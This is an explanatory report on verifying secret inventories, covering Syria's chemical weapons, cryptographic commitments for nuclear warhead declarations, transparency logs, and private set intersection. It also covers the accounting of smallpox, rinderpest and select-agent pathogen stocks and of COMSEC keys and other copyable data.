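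Later searches of Iraq, first by inspectors and then by an occupying army with access to the whole country, found old remnants but no active stockpile. In Syria, inspectors with the new government's help found undeclared munitions after visiting only a fraction of the suspected sites.

Some of the material behind the OPCW's 19 open issues may no longer exist. Syria now has unrecorded destruction too, because Israel bombed what its foreign minister called "residual chemical weapons capabilities" after Assad fell, before any inspector had measured what was there. Assad's officials may also have used or destroyed weapons without recording it. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible.

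If the inspectors cannot find some of the missing agent, they will have to choose, as UNSCOM did, between recording it as destroyed without being able to verify that and leaving a gap that may look like a hidden stock. More concerning, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about. Syria's army opened an investigation, and in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for the final results.

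## Comparing secret inventories with cryptographic commitments

A state that fears attack has good reason not to hand over a list of where its weapons are. But without a list, the verifier has nothing to check, and a state that does supply one can keep amending it, as Syria did with its chemical weapons. A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret record, so the custodian can reveal the record later but cannot change it. A state could write down its whole inventory today, publish only the commitment, and reveal the inventory years later, all at once or in parts.

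### Why hashing "47 warheads" is not enough

Commitments usually rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Anyone can calculate a hash quickly, but it should be practically impossible to recover a message from its hash or to find two messages with the same hash.

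Suppose a state hashes the words "47 warheads" and publishes the result. An opponent can't reverse the hash, but he can hash "0 warheads", "1 warheads" and so on up to "10,000 warheads" and look for the one that matches, which takes a laptop less than a second. A longer hash would not help, because there are still only about ten thousand plausible messages.

The state can prevent this by adding a long random number, r, and publishing

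C = H(r, "47 warheads"),

where H is the hash function. If r has 256 bits, the opponent would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values, a number with 78 digits. To open the commitment, the state reveals r and the message, and the verifier hashes them and checks that the result is C.

A dishonest state has a somewhat easier task than a snooping opponent. Before publishing its hash, it can search for two messages with the same hash, one beginning "47 warheads" and the other "30 warheads", and later reveal whichever suits it. Because it can vary the random number in both messages, it needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would still take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

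A flaw in the hash function is a more realistic danger, and it matters because an inventory may have to stay sealed for decades. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) point out in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that people had expected this failure for years, and that such warning would normally leave time to redo the commitments with a stronger function.

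### Opening one record out of four

With a single commitment to the whole inventory, the state has to open everything or nothing. A hash tree lets it open one record at a time. Suppose the state has four sites. It writes a record for each and hashes each record with its own random number, which gives L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then hashes these values in pairs:

P = H(L1, L2)

Q = H(L3, L4)

T = H(P, Q)

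The state publishes only T. To open the record for Site 4, it gives the verifier that record with its random number, plus L3 and P. The verifier calculates L4 from the record, Q from L3 and L4, and T from P and Q. If the result matches the published T, the record was part of the original declaration. (Philippe and colleagues draw the same four-site tree, but their caption leaves out the value that corresponds to P, and the verifier can't reach the top without it.)

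The verifier has learned nothing about the other three sites, because L3 and P are hashes of records with random numbers in them. If the state had left the random number out of L3, the verifier could guess the record for Site 3 as easily as it could guess "47 warheads".

The proof stays short even for very large inventories, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash. To open one record out of a million, the state has to supply about 20 hashes.

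### An escrow for North Korea

Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow, a kind of sealed deposit, for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States has asked for a complete declaration at the start, but this would give it a list of targets that would still be useful if the talks collapsed. Glaser and Philippe had earlier suggested, in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), that nuclear-armed states commit to their warhead records now, so that they could later prove where a particular weapon had been.

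The 2019 design divides the map of North Korea into a grid of squares of one minute of latitude and longitude, each a little under two kilometres from north to south. Each of the grid's 151,200 points has its own place in the tree. Only 100 to 200 of them are likely to contain a site to declare, and for the rest the state commits to the statement that nothing is there. An outsider cannot tell the two kinds of point apart, so the tree doesn't show where the sites are or how many exist.

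North Korea would publish the top hash before or during negotiations, and would also agree to freeze production and stop moving weapons between sites. Each site's record has an outer part, which gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and an inner part, which gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The outer part contains a hash of the inner part, so the state can admit that a depot exists months before it says what the depot holds. The inner part needs a random number of its own, because otherwise anyone who had seen the outer part could guess the number of warheads. The record also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

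Suppose the sealed record for one depot lists 12 warheads. North Korea opens the record shortly before an inspection, and the inspectors count 15. With an ordinary declaration, it could submit a correction and say it had always meant 15. With a cryptographic commitment, it can explain the discrepancy but cannot change the recorded 12. Inspectors cannot tell from the commitment whether the 12 was a lie or a typing error. North Korea could also remove the extra three warheads before the inspectors arrive, so satellites would have to watch for movements that break the freeze.

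The chance of detecting false records depends on who chooses the sites. Suppose 10 of 150 records are false. If inspectors open and visit 30 at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If North Korea chooses the order, it can leave all ten until last, and the first 140 inspections will find no false records. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random selection would give more confidence but expect North Korea to prefer its own order, perhaps starting with sites that are already known. Random selection would also require the state to commit to a numbered list of its sites as well, because a random grid square is empty about 999 times in 1,000.

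The empty squares are useful when the United States suspects an undeclared site. It names the coordinates, and North Korea opens that one square. If the square contains a declared site, the inspectors can wait their turn, but if it is empty, North Korea must accept a special inspection there. The exchange shows North Korea what American intelligence has noticed and may confirm a target for the United States.

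However, cryptography cannot force a state to open a record. North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in 1993 and could refuse to open a record in the same way.

### A passport for each warhead

The escrow works best when warheads stay in place, but warheads in a working arsenal move between depots, go in for maintenance and eventually go to a dismantling plant. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system in which the United States and Russia would keep a "passport" for every warhead.

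Each event adds an entry to the passport that records the time, the place, the warhead's status, the identity numbers of certain components, the operation and the people responsible. The owner builds a small hash tree over these fields and sends the top value to the other country, so the owner can later reveal the place without revealing the time. Each entry also includes the top value of the previous entry for the same warhead. This chain fixes the order of the entries and which ones belong together, so the owner cannot later attach a maintenance record to a different warhead. The other country can't tell which entries concern the same warhead until the owner reveals some of these links.

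Each entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, the treaty requires a rail journey between two Russian sites to take 72 to 80 hours. Russia commits to one entry when the train is loaded and another when it arrives. The proof shows the United States that the gap between the two times is within the limits, without revealing the times or the sites. If a blizzard delays the train for a day, Russia cannot produce a valid proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the reason. The United States then either accepts the explanation or takes the matter to a joint commission.

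Other rules require that entries be in chronological order, that every location be on an agreed list, and that a warhead handed to a rail crew next travel by rail. Each rule checks a single entry or compares it with the previous one. None limits the total number of warheads, so these proofs would not show that a country was below a treaty ceiling. The designers' accounts differ on whether the total would be visible. Brown (2023), in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, reports that the first exchange of data would reveal how many warheads each side had, while Perry and Zhukov say that the commitments hide this number too.

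At agreed intervals, each country can challenge the other to open particular fields. Suppose Russia learns that one American entry records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The link to the previous entry is also open, and maintenance does not move a warhead, so Russia can infer that the same warhead was already at Pantex at the time of the previous entry. Brown quotes the project's technical leader, William Moon, comparing the process to the game Battleship. A country can use old intelligence to choose its questions without having to say what it already knows.

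### Assumptions and tests

The passport system assumes that both countries feed it accurate data from their existing warhead databases. Perry and Zhukov argue that a country has strong reasons to keep these accurate, since it could otherwise lose track of its own weapons. This is a good reason to expect an accurate database, but the proofs cannot show that a country sends abroad the same entries it uses at home. The 2025 design requires a commitment as soon as an event occurs, whereas Moon expected notifications 30 to 90 days later. That delay could let a custodian see what had leaked before deciding what to report.

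The proofs also depend on secret numbers that are generated during setup and should then be destroyed. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements, so neither country could let the other run the setup alone.

Neither country trusts the other's hash functions, so the design joins an American hash of each record to a Russian one. A cheat would have to break both functions to change a record unnoticed. Perry and Zhukov present this as protection against a weakness in either function, but joining the hashes doesn't protect secrecy in the same way. If one function leaked part of its input, anyone could read that part from the joined hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest more complex combinations that preserve each of the properties a commitment needs.

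In tests on a rented cloud server, producing the proof for one entry took about 37 minutes, and checking it took about 23 milliseconds. A verifier receiving 10,000 entries a day for 30 years would need to store about 22 gigabytes. Producing 10,000 proofs a day would keep about 260 such servers running continuously, which a nuclear-armed state could easily afford. A hash function designed for this kind of proof would reduce the work considerably, but the scheme uses established national standards for political reasons.

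All of these tests used invented warheads. The team demonstrated an earlier version on 13 December 2022 to 25 people from the White House, government departments, laboratories and other organisations, using 50 made-up passports. Moon said attempts to break the system would come later. The team's only Russian contact at the time was the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the two groups had not discussed cryptography. Neither Brown nor Perry and Zhukov report a trial with real warhead records or in a working depot.

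### One log, many readers

Two countries can send each other commitments directly. When there are many verifiers, a custodian could give each a different commitment. A public append-only log is meant to prevent this. Its operator can add entries at the end but cannot change or delete old ones without detection. The operator regularly publishes a signed checkpoint containing the log's length and the top hash of a tree built over its entries. With a few more hashes, the operator can prove that the log at a new checkpoint begins with the entire log from an earlier one.

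A dishonest operator can still keep two lists. Suppose custodian A runs a log and shows custodian B a list recording that A sent 20 canisters, but shows an inspector a list recording 18. Each list grows correctly from day to day, so neither reader notices anything wrong. They would find the fraud immediately if they compared checkpoints, but readers of a public log rarely know each other.

Independent witnesses compare successive versions of the list for readers. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if the new list extends the old one. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

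Suppose the rule is three signatures out of five. Two conflicting lists would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. But if one of the five is dishonest, it can sign both lists, and the operator can get the other two signatures for each list by showing it to a different pair of honest witnesses. Requiring four signatures prevents this, but then if one of the other witnesses is not working, the dishonest one can block the log by refusing to sign.

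Witnesses don't check whether the entries are true and don't need to be able to read them, so an inventory log could consist entirely of commitments. Rival governments might make good witnesses, since they would be unlikely to cover for one another.

This technology is in everyday use for software, although the witness networks are still small. transparency.dev describes 15 witness devices held by separate custodians, but a single team is responsible for all of them, and the site says more independent groups are needed. Public logs also record the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) states that a dishonest operator could still show different versions of those logs to different readers.

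### Finding mismatches without exchanging lists

Custodians often need to compare records with each other as well as prove claims to a verifier. Suppose A has a list of 1,000 shipments to B, and B has a list of what it received. They want to find the entries that disagree without showing each other the rest. If they exchange hashes of the entries, each can guess plausible shipments and test them against the other's hashes, as the opponent did with the warheads.

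A better method is private set intersection. *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, a page from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as finding the elements that two private sets have in common without revealing the others. EthSystems' *Private Set Intersection (DH-based)* describes a version in which each custodian disguises the entries with its own secret number, and the result is the same whichever custodian goes first.

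As a toy example, suppose A and B turn each entry into a number and do all their arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. A's secret number is 3, B's is 5, and the entry "batch 7, 20 canisters" becomes 4.

- A raises 4 to the power 3, which leaves 18, and sends that to B. B raises 18 to the power 5, which leaves 3.
- If B has the same entry, it raises 4 to the power 5, which leaves 12, and sends that to A. A raises 12 to the power 3, which also leaves 3.

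The results are the same, so the entries match. If B had written "batch 7, 18 canisters", encoded as 9, the same steps would give 6, showing that the entries differ. Anyone could break this example by trying every possible secret number, so real systems use vastly larger numbers.

The custodians can also find out what kind of mismatch they have by comparing only the transaction numbers first, and then the complete entries. If 999 of 1,000 transaction numbers match but only 997 complete entries do, one shipment has no receipt and two have receipts that differ in some detail. A and B then need to discuss only those three shipments, and the other 997 stay private.

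The method matches only identical entries. An entry for 450 kg fails to match one for 449 kg, just as it would fail to match one for 45 kg. IAEA staff can pair entries that nearly match by hand, but nobody could do that with disguised entries, so states would have to standardise their records first.

A dishonest custodian can also try to learn what is on the other's list by adding invented entries to its own and seeing which ones match. Chielle and Maniatakos (2025), in *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases with Cuckoo Hashing*, note that most research assumes both parties follow the rules. An outside verifier could require both custodians to commit to their lists before the comparison, then open a few entries at random to check that they are genuine. Those commitments would also keep the custodians from using the private comparison to agree on a false figure.

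### Fixed but false

All of these methods start from what the custodian chose to write down. If a country has 100 warheads and makes passports for only 95, all 95 can have an unbroken chain, valid proofs and a truthful answer to every challenge. The commitments guarantee that the country will give the same account next year, without showing that it is true.

In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) examine two ways to cheat the passport system. A country could keep a "shadow stockpile" at undeclared sites. It could also send an undeclared warhead everywhere alongside a declared one, so that the two had practically the same history and needed only one passport.

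In their report, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman estimates how well challenges would expose fake entries. If 10% of the entries are fake, 20 random challenges have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of missing all of them. This estimate assumes that the challenger recognises every fake he opens. In practice, a fabricated entry opens just as a true one does, so he can recognise it only if a satellite image, an informant or an inspection contradicts it. If he has such evidence for one fake in five, each challenge has only a 2% chance of exposing a fake, and 20 challenges would miss every fake about two times in three. Challenges cannot reveal the five warheads with no passports, because those warheads have no entries to open.

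Commitments make lying riskier, because a country has to settle on a false entry before it knows what evidence the other side has. They are therefore most useful when there is plenty of outside evidence to check them against. Pomper and colleagues propose collecting more of it by putting tamper-resistant sensors on the trucks, cranes, railcars and gates that handle warheads. Every movement in a warhead's passport should then have a matching sensor record. Inspectors could also visit suspect sites, and radiation detectors that can count warheads could reveal two travelling as one. Pomper and colleagues use an illustrative 5% chance of detecting each secret transfer. At that rate, a country that made 14 transfers would be slightly more likely than not to be caught.

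They concede that one or two hidden warheads would be hard to find, but argue that so few would hardly matter while arsenals are large. Even an honest passport entry may not establish what a container holds. According to Moon, Russian crews do not open a warhead's container during transport or storage, so the entry records the movement of a container. The evidence for its contents is the signature of the official who accepted it at the factory.

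Philippe and colleagues mention that a state could also commit to its production records. To hide five warheads, it would then have to falsify decades of reactor logs before committing to them, and inspectors might still detect the falsification from the graphite in its reactors.

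## Pathogen stocks, which can be regrown from a small sample

Someone with the right skills can grow a full stock of a virus or bacterium from a tiny live sample, so the amount in a freezer today is poor evidence of how much there was last year or could be next month. UNSCOM had to infer Iraq's biological programme from its imports of growth media rather than from a material balance.

Suppose a laboratory lists 40 vials of a virus, and a researcher steals five and grows five replacements. The physical inventory still matches the book inventory. It would also match if the researcher took a drop from one vial and put the vial back. Replacements for stolen plutonium would have to come from another store, which would then be short.

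A laboratory that destroys 39 of its 40 vials of a pathogen can regrow the whole stock from the last one, whereas a state that disposes of 39 of its 40 kg of plutonium has too little left for a bomb by the IAEA's reckoning.

Because viruses and bacteria can be regrown from a small sample, American regulations treat them differently from toxins, which do not multiply. Laboratories record toxins by amount, in units such as milligrams, and small amounts are exempt. They record viruses and bacteria by container, and no quantity is exempt.

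An inventory of pathogens lists each container, its location, the people with access to it, and every transfer and destruction. If a log shows that a researcher took out vial 17 at ten o'clock and returned it at eleven, an auditor knows whom to ask about that hour but can't tell from the log what happened to the contents. Laboratories try to cover this gap with cameras and by requiring two people to be present for critical steps.

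### The two smallpox repositories

The World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. According to UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, laboratories worldwide were asked to hand over their remaining samples to two repositories. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other to VECTOR, a Russian state research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

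Both report on their collections to a WHO advisory committee, which also oversees all research with the live virus. WHO (2022) gives the figures they presented in November 2021.

| | CDC | VECTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings in November 2021 | 360 isolates in two long-term stores | 120 strains |
| Not yet sequenced | 15 | 88 |
| Latest WHO inspection | 27 April–1 May 2026 | 3–8 November 2025 |

An isolate is virus from one source, usually one patient, and it may fill several vials. A missing vial therefore wouldn't show up in the published figures. If CDC kept three vials of an isolate and lost one, it would still have 360 isolates. The figures also don't change when staff use some of an isolate. CDC used live virus 28 times in 2021. VECTOR also worked with live virus but reported the same 120 strains as the year before. An isolate leaves the list only when researchers use up all of it, as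 CDC had done with about 70 others over the years.

The repositories also report some movements within their buildings. In April 2021 one of CDC's long-term freezers failed, and staff moved the samples to another, where they stayed until 2 August. CDC informed WHO of the move in writing.

WHO is supposed to inspect each repository every two years. Inspectors visit after the laboratories have shut down for maintenance and decontamination, so that they can enter areas they could not otherwise reach. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta by international experts in May 2017. Two representatives of VECTOR attended as observers but had to leave for the team's closed discussions. It is useful for rival custodians to watch each other's inspections, because each has a reason to object if the other gets an easier one.

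Two of the inspectors entered the long-term store. The team examined the storage areas, the instruction manual and the logbooks, and praised the electronic inventory, which records changes automatically and which American regulators verify every year. The team also chose an archived recording of a transfer and checked that staff had followed the written procedure. The section on inventory does not mention counting the vials against the list or testing their contents. These inspections cover safety and security, and CDC remains responsible for the virus, according to the report.

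Inspectors grade their findings from priority 1, where improvement is advisable, to priority 3, where immediate correction is required. They made no new priority 3 findings in 2017. According to WHO (2026), the inspectors who visited Atlanta this year found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a follow-up action plan.

Inspections have sometimes fallen well behind the two-year schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 visits since 2009, eight to Atlanta and seven to VECTOR in Koltsovo. VECTOR had no inspection between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic delayed one visit, which WHO rescheduled for December 2021 and then postponed again because of inspectors' availability. If a vial had gone missing in the spring of 2019, outsiders would have had no chance to notice for more than four years.

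According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the World Health Assembly in 2024 endorsed keeping variola virus at the repositories for further research and plans another review in 2029, or sooner if needed.

### Reducing the number of rinderpest laboratories

Rinderpest, a cattle plague, is the only disease besides smallpox that humans have eradicated. The world was declared free of it in 2011, but many more laboratories held rinderpest virus than smallpox virus. A survey of 150 countries that year found material containing rinderpest virus in 44 laboratories in 35 countries. Some had live virulent virus and others had vaccine.

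The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) urged every country to destroy its stocks or move them to a secure facility, and offered help with both. The African Union recommended that its members destroy theirs or send them to its own veterinary vaccine centre. FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) jointly inspect and approve the laboratories that may keep the virus, and a yearly survey tracks who still holds it. The number of countries with stocks had fallen to 23 by 2013 and to 12 by 2021, when 14 institutes held the virus.

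WOAH now counts twelve institutions with samples, eight of them approved, but on another page it still reports at least 15 laboratories. The lower figure fits the downward trend better, but publishing two totals for such a short list makes it harder than it should be for an outsider to check the count.

These totals come from what laboratories declare. An approved facility that receives a laboratory's vials can confirm how many arrived, but when a laboratory destroys its vials there is no second custodian, and its own record is the only evidence unless somebody witnesses the destruction. A laboratory that forgot about a box in 2011 would not appear in any of the surveys.

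The approved facilities also have to keep reducing their stocks. WOAH members agreed in 2025 to destroy all non-essential material, according to a May 2026 resolution (WOAH, 2026). This includes field strains (the virus as it once circulated in animals) and plasmids (small loops of DNA that can carry viral genes). Facilities can keep material for vaccines. Destroying vials does little to limit how much virus a facility could grow, but reducing the number of facilities leaves fewer freezers to guard and fewer people with access.

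### Sequencing before destruction

The usual objection to destroying the last samples is that scientists might need them later. One answer is to read and store the virus's genetic sequence first. Britain's Pirbright Institute did this before destroying its rinderpest archive in 2019. For smallpox, the original plan was to sequence the virus and destroy it by the end of 1993, but the Assembly kept postponing the destruction.

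Sequencing the smallpox collections has taken longer than expected. WHO's plan for 2020–2023 set VECTOR a target of sequencing 50 of its 88 remaining isolates. The WHO committee wants all of them sequenced, because the sequences help researchers check diagnostic tests and identify variants that might resist drugs. It recommended sequencing directly from the old specimens, which reduces work with live virus.

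A sequence also helps with accounting. If somebody finds an unlabelled vial, a laboratory can compare its contents with the stored sequences and perhaps tell which collection it came from. But a sequence cannot fully replace the sample, because scientists cannot go back to a destroyed vial to check a doubtful reading or test how the virus behaves.

Destroying the smallpox vials no longer puts the virus permanently out of reach. The WHO committee noted in 2021 that a laboratory had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before the laboratory's country reported its first case. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) considers the two sanctioned smallpox collections in light of advances in reading, editing and synthesising genomes. A count of the vials in Atlanta and Koltsovo is less useful if someone could make the virus without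 them.

WHO has responded by barring laboratories other than the two repositories from holding DNA that makes up more than 20% of the smallpox genome, and the advisory committee oversees the distribution of DNA to researchers. Such a limit works for tubes of DNA in a freezer, but not for the genome's sequence, which is a data file that anyone can copy.

### American rules for dangerous pathogens

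Most dangerous pathogens are still used in many laboratories, so nobody could gather them in two places, as smallpox was. The United States regulates those it considers most threatening as "select agents", under a programme run jointly by CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). CDC therefore both regulates dangerous pathogens and holds smallpox, which makes WHO's inspections in Atlanta more valuable.

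A laboratory must register, get government approval for each person with access, and keep a current inventory of everything in long-term storage. It has to record who removed or returned an item, when, and for what purpose. The inventory excludes material in day-to-day use, which other records must cover.

The sender and recipient each complete part of the same transfer form, and the programme must approve the transfer before anything leaves. The recipient must confirm the arrival within two business days and immediately report any package that is more than 48 hours late. By comparison, the IAEA may not learn of a domestic nuclear shipment for sixty days.

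If the form lists 12 vials and only 11 arrive, the discrepancy shows up within days, while both laboratories and the courier can still remember what they did. But if all 12 arrive, the matching reports don't show that the sender has given up the agent, because it may have kept a little and grown more. Transit matching provides much stronger evidence for uranium, because a nuclear plant that ships 10 kg has 10 kg less.

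The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that in 2024, the latest year with annual figures, it denied 18 people access and carried out 196 inspections. CDC did 119 of the inspections, APHIS did 24, and the two agencies did 53 together. APHIS says that laboratories complied with the rules overall and that none of the few reported thefts, losses and releases posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

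An older CDC report to Congress, *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, covers 83 reported incidents from February 2003 to the end of 2006. Nine turned out not to involve a select agent, 46 were possible releases and 28 were possible losses, so none was classed as a theft. Of the 28 possible losses, 12 were incomplete shipments and ten were inventory discrepancies.

### Vials that nobody had listed

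On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found old boxes in a cold storage area on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The laboratory was about to move, and the scientist was taking an inventory, according to Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged*. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reports that 16 vials from the 1950s went to CDC in Atlanta for testing.

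The FDA counted 327 vials in the boxes, some labelled dengue or influenza. CDC confirmed smallpox in six of the 16 vials it received, and the virus in two of the six was still alive. The United States had been one of the two authorised custodians for decades, and its official list was wrong the whole time. Even a full count of the vials in Atlanta by WHO's inspectors would have missed these, because they were stored elsewhere.

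Fort Detrick in Maryland, home of the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Early in 2009 a spot check found 20 vials of a virus in a box that should have held 16. The laboratory suspended most of its work with select agents and went through all its freezers. In June it announced that it had found more than 9,200 vials that were not in its database, out of about 70,000. Some dated from the Korean War. Officials said that many were working stocks left behind by researchers who had moved on.

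The Army thought it very unlikely that anyone had taken a vial but could not rule it out. Its caution was justified, because if someone had removed an unlisted vial in 2005, the database would not have shown it.

### Vials that were listed but missing

The Institut Pasteur in Paris announced in April 2014 that staff taking inventory could not find 2,349 tubes on its list, which contained fragments of the SARS virus. It called in the French medicines safety agency to investigate. Experts concluded that the tubes could not infect anyone because they held only parts of the virus, and the institute considered human error much more likely than theft.

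In December 2024 the government of Queensland, Australia, disclosed that 323 vials were missing from its public health virology laboratory. Nearly 100 contained Hendra virus, which can kill horses and people, 223 contained lyssavirus, and two contained hantavirus. The government said the lapse happened in 2021, when a freezer broke down and staff moved its contents without completing the paperwork. The laboratory noticed that the vials were missing in August 2023. Officials thought somebody had most likely destroyed them without recording it, but could not prove this, and the government ordered a formal investigation.

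Staff can find missing vials by looking for each one on the list, but to find unlisted vials they have to open every freezer, including those they believe to be empty or irrelevant. If a laboratory has both missing and unlisted vials, the two can cancel out in a simple count, so staff have to match the vials to the list one by one.

American reporting rules have blurred the distinction. Laboratories reported unexpected finds on the form for thefts, losses and releases, although a find is closer to the opposite of a loss. According to the Federal Register, the agencies proposed a specific requirement to report discoveries in January 2024. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting* describes a separate form for discoveries, which would also apply to laboratories outside the programme. Including those laboratories is sensible, because a laboratory that doesn't know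 it has a select agent is unlikely to have registered.

### Deterrent or housekeeping?

Defenders of container inventories argue that these inventories make theft riskier. A thief who takes a whole vial leaves a gap in a numbered rack, and the access records narrow the suspects to a handful of people. The approval process also keeps some people from getting access at all. Defenders say a working deterrent would explain the lack of thefts in the reports from 2003 to 2006.

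Sceptics can explain the same reports differently. An inventory cannot detect the theft of a drop, so the absence of reported thefts may only mean that competent thieves go undetected. The most serious known case supports the sceptics. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a flask at Fort Detrick, and that one of the laboratory's own researchers had sent them. He died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the culprit was authorised to open the flask and could take some of the anthrax without removing the flask itself.

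Even a missing vial is hard to detect by sampling. Testing 50 of the 200 plutonium drums was enough only because a thief would need eight of them. A thief may need only one vial of a pathogen, so in a store of 70,000 vials, inspectors would have to check 63,000 for a 90% chance of noticing that one was gone. A laboratory with barcoded vials and patient staff can do this occasionally, as Fort Detrick did, but a team visiting for a week cannot.

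The sceptics seem right to doubt that inventories deter theft. Inventories mostly reveal incomplete shipments, forgotten boxes and careless destruction, and controlling who can enter the laboratory probably does more to stop a thief. But poor record-keeping also weakens security. When Queensland's laboratory noticed the missing vials, two years after the freezer broke down, it had no record that would have let investigators determine whether the vials had been stolen or routinely disposed of.

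## Keeping account of digital data that can be copied

Copying a computer file immediately produces a perfect duplicate and leaves the original unchanged, whereas someone who steals a drop of virus still has to grow it. The stock balances that work for canisters and plutonium therefore can't detect the copying of classified documents, hacking tools, cryptographic keys or AI model weights.

### The seventh copy

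Suppose custodians A and B each hold three authorised copies of a secret file, each on a registered storage device. An insider at A makes a seventh copy on a private drive and takes it home. When inspectors visit both custodians the next morning, they find all six registered devices, and the hash of each file is correct. The book inventory and the physical inventory are both six, so comparing them does not reveal the seventh copy.

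If the insider had stolen one of six canisters, the inspectors would have found five, or five and a dummy. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so they don't need a dummy to hide the theft.

If a custodian copies a file and keeps the copy without recording it, the original stays in place, so no inventory shows a shortage. Comparing custodians' records doesn't reveal the copy, because it never passed between them. Looking for evidence of past production doesn't reveal it either, because copying uses up no raw material and leaves no waste.

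Reconciliation is still worth doing because it can reveal a lost drive or an altered file, but it cannot detect unauthorised copies. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has copied the file. The inspection would find no discrepancy either way, so the verifier's estimate should stay at 10%, even after weekly inspections.

### What can be counted instead

Copying a file does not change it, but a thief needs access to the file, something to store the copy on and a way to get the copy out. A custodian can keep records of all three.

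| What the custodian counts | What the count can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registered copies | A lost or altered copy | Any copy that nobody registered |
| Storage devices | A missing disk or drive | Copying onto a private device |
| Decryption keys | Who is able to read an encrypted file | A copied key, or a file copied after decryption |
| Access events | Who opened or copied the file, and when | Misuse by someone with a good reason to open it, and anything that bypasses the log |
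| Outgoing data | A large transfer over a monitored connection | A small file, a drive in a pocket, a photograph of a screen |

Measuring outgoing data works best for very large files. If a connection can carry only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to send out a 1,000-gigabyte file, unless the thief can compress it. The method works poorly for small secrets such as a 32-byte cryptographic key, which fits in a short e-mail.

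Access logs and transfer records must be made when someone copies the data, because no later inspection can replace them. If inspectors miss an inventory, by contrast, they can count the drives a week later. Logs should also be stored where the people being monitored cannot change them, because an administrator who can copy a file can often edit the log as well.

### How the United States accounts for its keys

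U.S. rules for communications security (COMSEC) show how far careful accounting can go with secret data. COMSEC material includes encryption machines, code books and the keys for encrypting and decrypting messages. The Navy manual *EKMS-1E* (2017) sets out the procedures for the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard.

A command that holds keys has an account, and its commanding officer appoints a manager in writing to run it. A central office of record keeps its own list of what the account should contain. Each type of material has an accountability code that determines how closely the central office tracks it.

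| Code | Form | Who keeps track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | The central office, by serial number, from production to destruction |
| 2 | Physical | The central office, by quantity, from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | The account, by quantity, after it reports the first receipt |
| 6 | Electronic | The central office, from production to destruction |
| 7 | Electronic | The facility that generated the key |

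The code is separate from the secrecy classification, which governs storage and access. Even an unclassified item can have code 1.

When one account sends another a canister of code 1 key tape, the sender reports the transfer to the central office, and the receiver has three business days from the canister's arrival to report receiving it. If no receipt comes, the sender follows up with the receiver 30, 40 and 50 days after the shipment, and eventually has to report an incident.

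Twice a year the central office asks each account for its list and sends back the differences. An item is "short" if only the central record lists it, and "excess" if only the account's record does. The account manager has to resolve every difference within 90 days, for example by supplying a missing transfer or destruction report. A monthly message names the accounts that miss this deadline. Each account also carries out a physical inventory, in which two people look at each physical item and read its title, edition and any serial number.

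Two authorised people must also be present when material in the account is destroyed, except in an extreme emergency, and they complete the report immediately afterwards. Their signatures matter because destroyed material is hard to audit. The two people can confirm that they burned a particular tape, but they cannot rule out that someone photographed it earlier.

Key tape, which holds keys in physical form, comes in sealed protective packaging. Staff inspect the packaging for tampering and may not open it just to take an inventory. An intact package suggests that nobody has read or copied the tape.

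Electronic keys have no physical wrapper. The manager inventories them by checking the list in the account's software, and needs a witness only when a new manager is taking over. The central office then compares one database with another. This comparison would miss a key copied onto an unregistered device, because the copy would be in neither database.

The manual makes some allowance for copying. Loading a physical key into the software to send it to another account counts as reproduction and needs approval. Only electronic keys designated "copy none, move once" have an accounting number. That makes sense, because a serial number identifies a single item only if the system prevents identical copies.

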